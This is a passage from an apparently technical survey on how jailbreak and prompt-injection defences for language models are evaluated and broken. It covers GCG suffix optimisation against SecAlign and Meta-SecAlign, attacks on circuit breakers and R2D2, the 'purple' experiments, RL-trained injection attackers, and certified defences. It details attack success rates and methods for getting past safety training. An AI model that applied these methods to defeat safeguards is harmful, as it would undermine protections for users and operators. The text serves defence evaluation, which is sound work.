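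Meta-SecAlign, the successor, comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Claudini* tested both on 50 instructions not used to develop the attacks. The attacker had to make the model print one fixed word by changing a 20-token suffix. On the 70-billion-parameter model, optimisers designed by agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, and the best one from GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time. The strongest earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning.

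The agents had developed these optimisers on random targets and unrelated models, so the success on Meta-SecAlign came from better searching in general rather than from adapting to this defence. Even without the agents' work, an 82% success rate would have shown that the defence does not stop a white-box attacker.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the optimiser from Kimi K2.6 succeeded 92% of the time and the one from Claude Opus 4.6 84%. The computing budget was a tenth of that for the larger model, but each pass took about a ninth as many operations, so the number of passes was similar and the smaller budget does not explain the lower success rates. Kimi's optimiser failed on four cases, and the results do not show whether a working suffix exists for them.

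### Models trained against optimised attacks

SecAlign's training did not include optimised suffixes, but Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 on them in *HarmBench* (2024). To avoid running a full search for every training example, they kept a pool of adversarial suffixes and continually updated it with GCG. GCG rarely succeeded against the finished model. Andriushchenko and colleagues then got it to comply with all 50 of their requests, using random search together with a handwritten prompt that contained worked examples. This result shows that the training did not protect R2D2 against a different kind of prompt. Because R2D2 was unusually sensitive to such prompts, the result is not evidence that GCG had missed suffixes in the space it searched.

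Circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, train a model so that once it starts to produce harmful content, its hidden states become useless for continuing. The original evaluation included attacks that optimise free vectors, and these mostly failed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and succeeded every time. Success with free vectors doesn't show whether any text would also succeed. Geisler and colleagues later raised GCG's success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 50% by replacing the fixed target with their REINFORCE objective, which showed that successful texts exist for many requests.

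Defences against harmful replies are hard to judge because people disagree about what is harmful. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided this problem by choosing an unambiguous rule, that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three chat models on questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. The best training method kept the word out of every reply to ordinary test questions. When suffixes from GCG were added to the questions, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

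They then trained the models on such suffixes as well. The models resisted every new suffix that GCG had found against their previous versions, which could easily have passed for success. But when GCG attacked the newly trained models directly, it made two of them write the word in at least 91% of replies. The table shows the settings with which GCG found a working suffix:

| Model | Before any training | After ordinary training | After training on suffixes |
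|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tuned to follow instructions | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |

Training made the Llama model much harder to attack, although Kim and colleagues looked for settings that worked easily, not the smallest that would work. A standard test with 20 tokens and 500 steps would probably have failed against the trained model and made it look secure. On Vicuna, training on suffixes did not even make the search longer.

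### Twelve defences and a contest between people and programs

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the largest re-evaluation so far, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) hardly used gradients. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing the attack that seemed most likely to work against each one and giving it a large budget. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

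Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and a language model they trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks succeeded 98% of the time. The same kind of attacker broke circuit breakers on every request and StruQ in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported that a fixed set of attacks against agents succeeded 2% of the time, but a language model that repeatedly revised its own injections succeeded against it 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that write text directly.

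These results are strong evidence against the defences but weaker evidence about gradient search. The new attacks produced readable passages, often much longer than 20 tokens. Their success proves that a working prompt exists, but a search limited to a short suffix might have failed because no short suffix worked.

The comparison with people is more informative about search, because people and the program were looking for the same kind of input. More than 500 people entered a contest to inject instructions into agents, and 29 of its scenarios overlapped with those the automated search had attacked. People succeeded in all 29, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%) with up to 800 attempts in each. The other nine are in effect known-solution tests that the search failed, since a person had found a working input for each.

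This comparison favours the people somewhat, because it counts hundreds of contestants as one attacker and gives the program a single run per scenario. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

### Where stronger attacks still fail

Some models have resisted stronger attacks. In the purple experiments, the version of Llama 2 trained on suffixes never wrote the forbidden word while its usual chat format was in place. GCG, handwritten prompts and a combination of the two got it to write the word only with odd capitalisation, which the rule did not cover. GCG used up to 3,000 steps and 200 tokens, so this failure is stronger evidence of robustness than most, though nobody appears to have repeated the test with the much better optimisers available now. GCG succeeded on 92% of the questions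 when the format was removed, but an attacker who reaches the model through a chat service cannot remove it.

GPT-5 Mini also did better than the other models in Nasr and colleagues' automated tests. The search succeeded against it on 75% of tasks with no added defence and on 47% to 81% with various defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 100% and 71% to 99%. The researchers expect a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. Running each search for longer might not be enough, because most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, but separate runs could help. Some of the scenarios in which people always succeeded used GPT-5 Mini, so the automated search's failure on a task doesn't prove that no injection works.

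A certified defence offers a different kind of evidence, a proof that covers every input in a stated set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes such a defence against adversarial suffixes. Before the model answers, a program makes copies of the prompt with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a chosen limit. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every copy, and the program refuses the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

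Suppose the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request. One of the copies is then just the original request. If the filter flags that copy, the program refuses the prompt. This is true for all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes, so no search can find one that works.

The proof gives no guarantee if the filter misses the plain request, if the attacker rewords it, or if the suffix is longer than 20 tokens. Checking more versions of a prompt also gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless one. The number of checks depends heavily on which attacks the proof covers. Suffixes of up to 20 tokens require 21 checks per prompt. If the attacker could scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt, the program would have to check about 10¹⁴ versions.

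Other guarantees come from the design of the system around the model. A program that discards every reply containing "purple" solves the purple problem completely. No such program exists for harmful replies in general, because no exact rule defines them. Some agents are designed to choose their actions before the model reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add an action. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most scenarios. The designs suit only tasks whose steps do not depend on what the agent reads.

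### Checks that make a null result informative

Without a proof that no adversarial prompt exists, the strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did exist. Some natural checks of this were too weak in SecAlign's case. GCG broke the undefended models under the same conditions, and in Yang and colleagues' later test on Llama 3, running it for several times as many steps barely helped. Both findings seemed to support the defence, but working adversarial prompts existed in most cases.

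A developer can first run the search over vectors that don't have to match real tokens. This search almost always succeeds, so if it fails, the search was probably poor or the gradient misleading, as was the case for circuit breakers. Such a failure is the closest counterpart to the sign Athalye and colleagues looked for in image models, which was an attack that still failed when it could change the image without limit.

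A developer should vary more than the number of steps in the token search. Suffixes from weaker versions of the model were the most effective starting points against SecAlign, and a developer already has those versions. The test should also include different targets, longer suffixes, and at least one attack that does not use the gradient. If any attack succeeds on a case, the developer knows that a solution exists and can count how often the other attacks fail to find one. The developer must run the attacks anew on the final model, because the purple models resisted every old suffix but failed against new ones.

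These checks are still needed when a paper reports a statistical interval. Plain GCG's shared suffix failed on all 198 test prompts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, and Yang and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 0% to 1.9% for its success rate. Yet a suffix from Checkpoint-GCG worked on most of the same prompts. The interval was correct, but it applied only to GCG's suffix on similar prompts.

The most useful number is the share of existing solutions that the search finds on the hardened model. For the SecAlign version of Llama 3, at least 44 of 50 cases had a solution, and plain GCG solved six even with the same step limit as Checkpoint-GCG, so it succeeded on at most 14% of the cases that had one. If someone put the chance that a case had a solution at 50% before the search, a failure would lower that estimate only to about 46%. If the search found 95% of solutions, a failure would lower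 it to about 5%. Even a measured rate of 95% could be too optimistic, because developers can measure it only on cases where some attack has already succeeded, and those are probably the easier ones.
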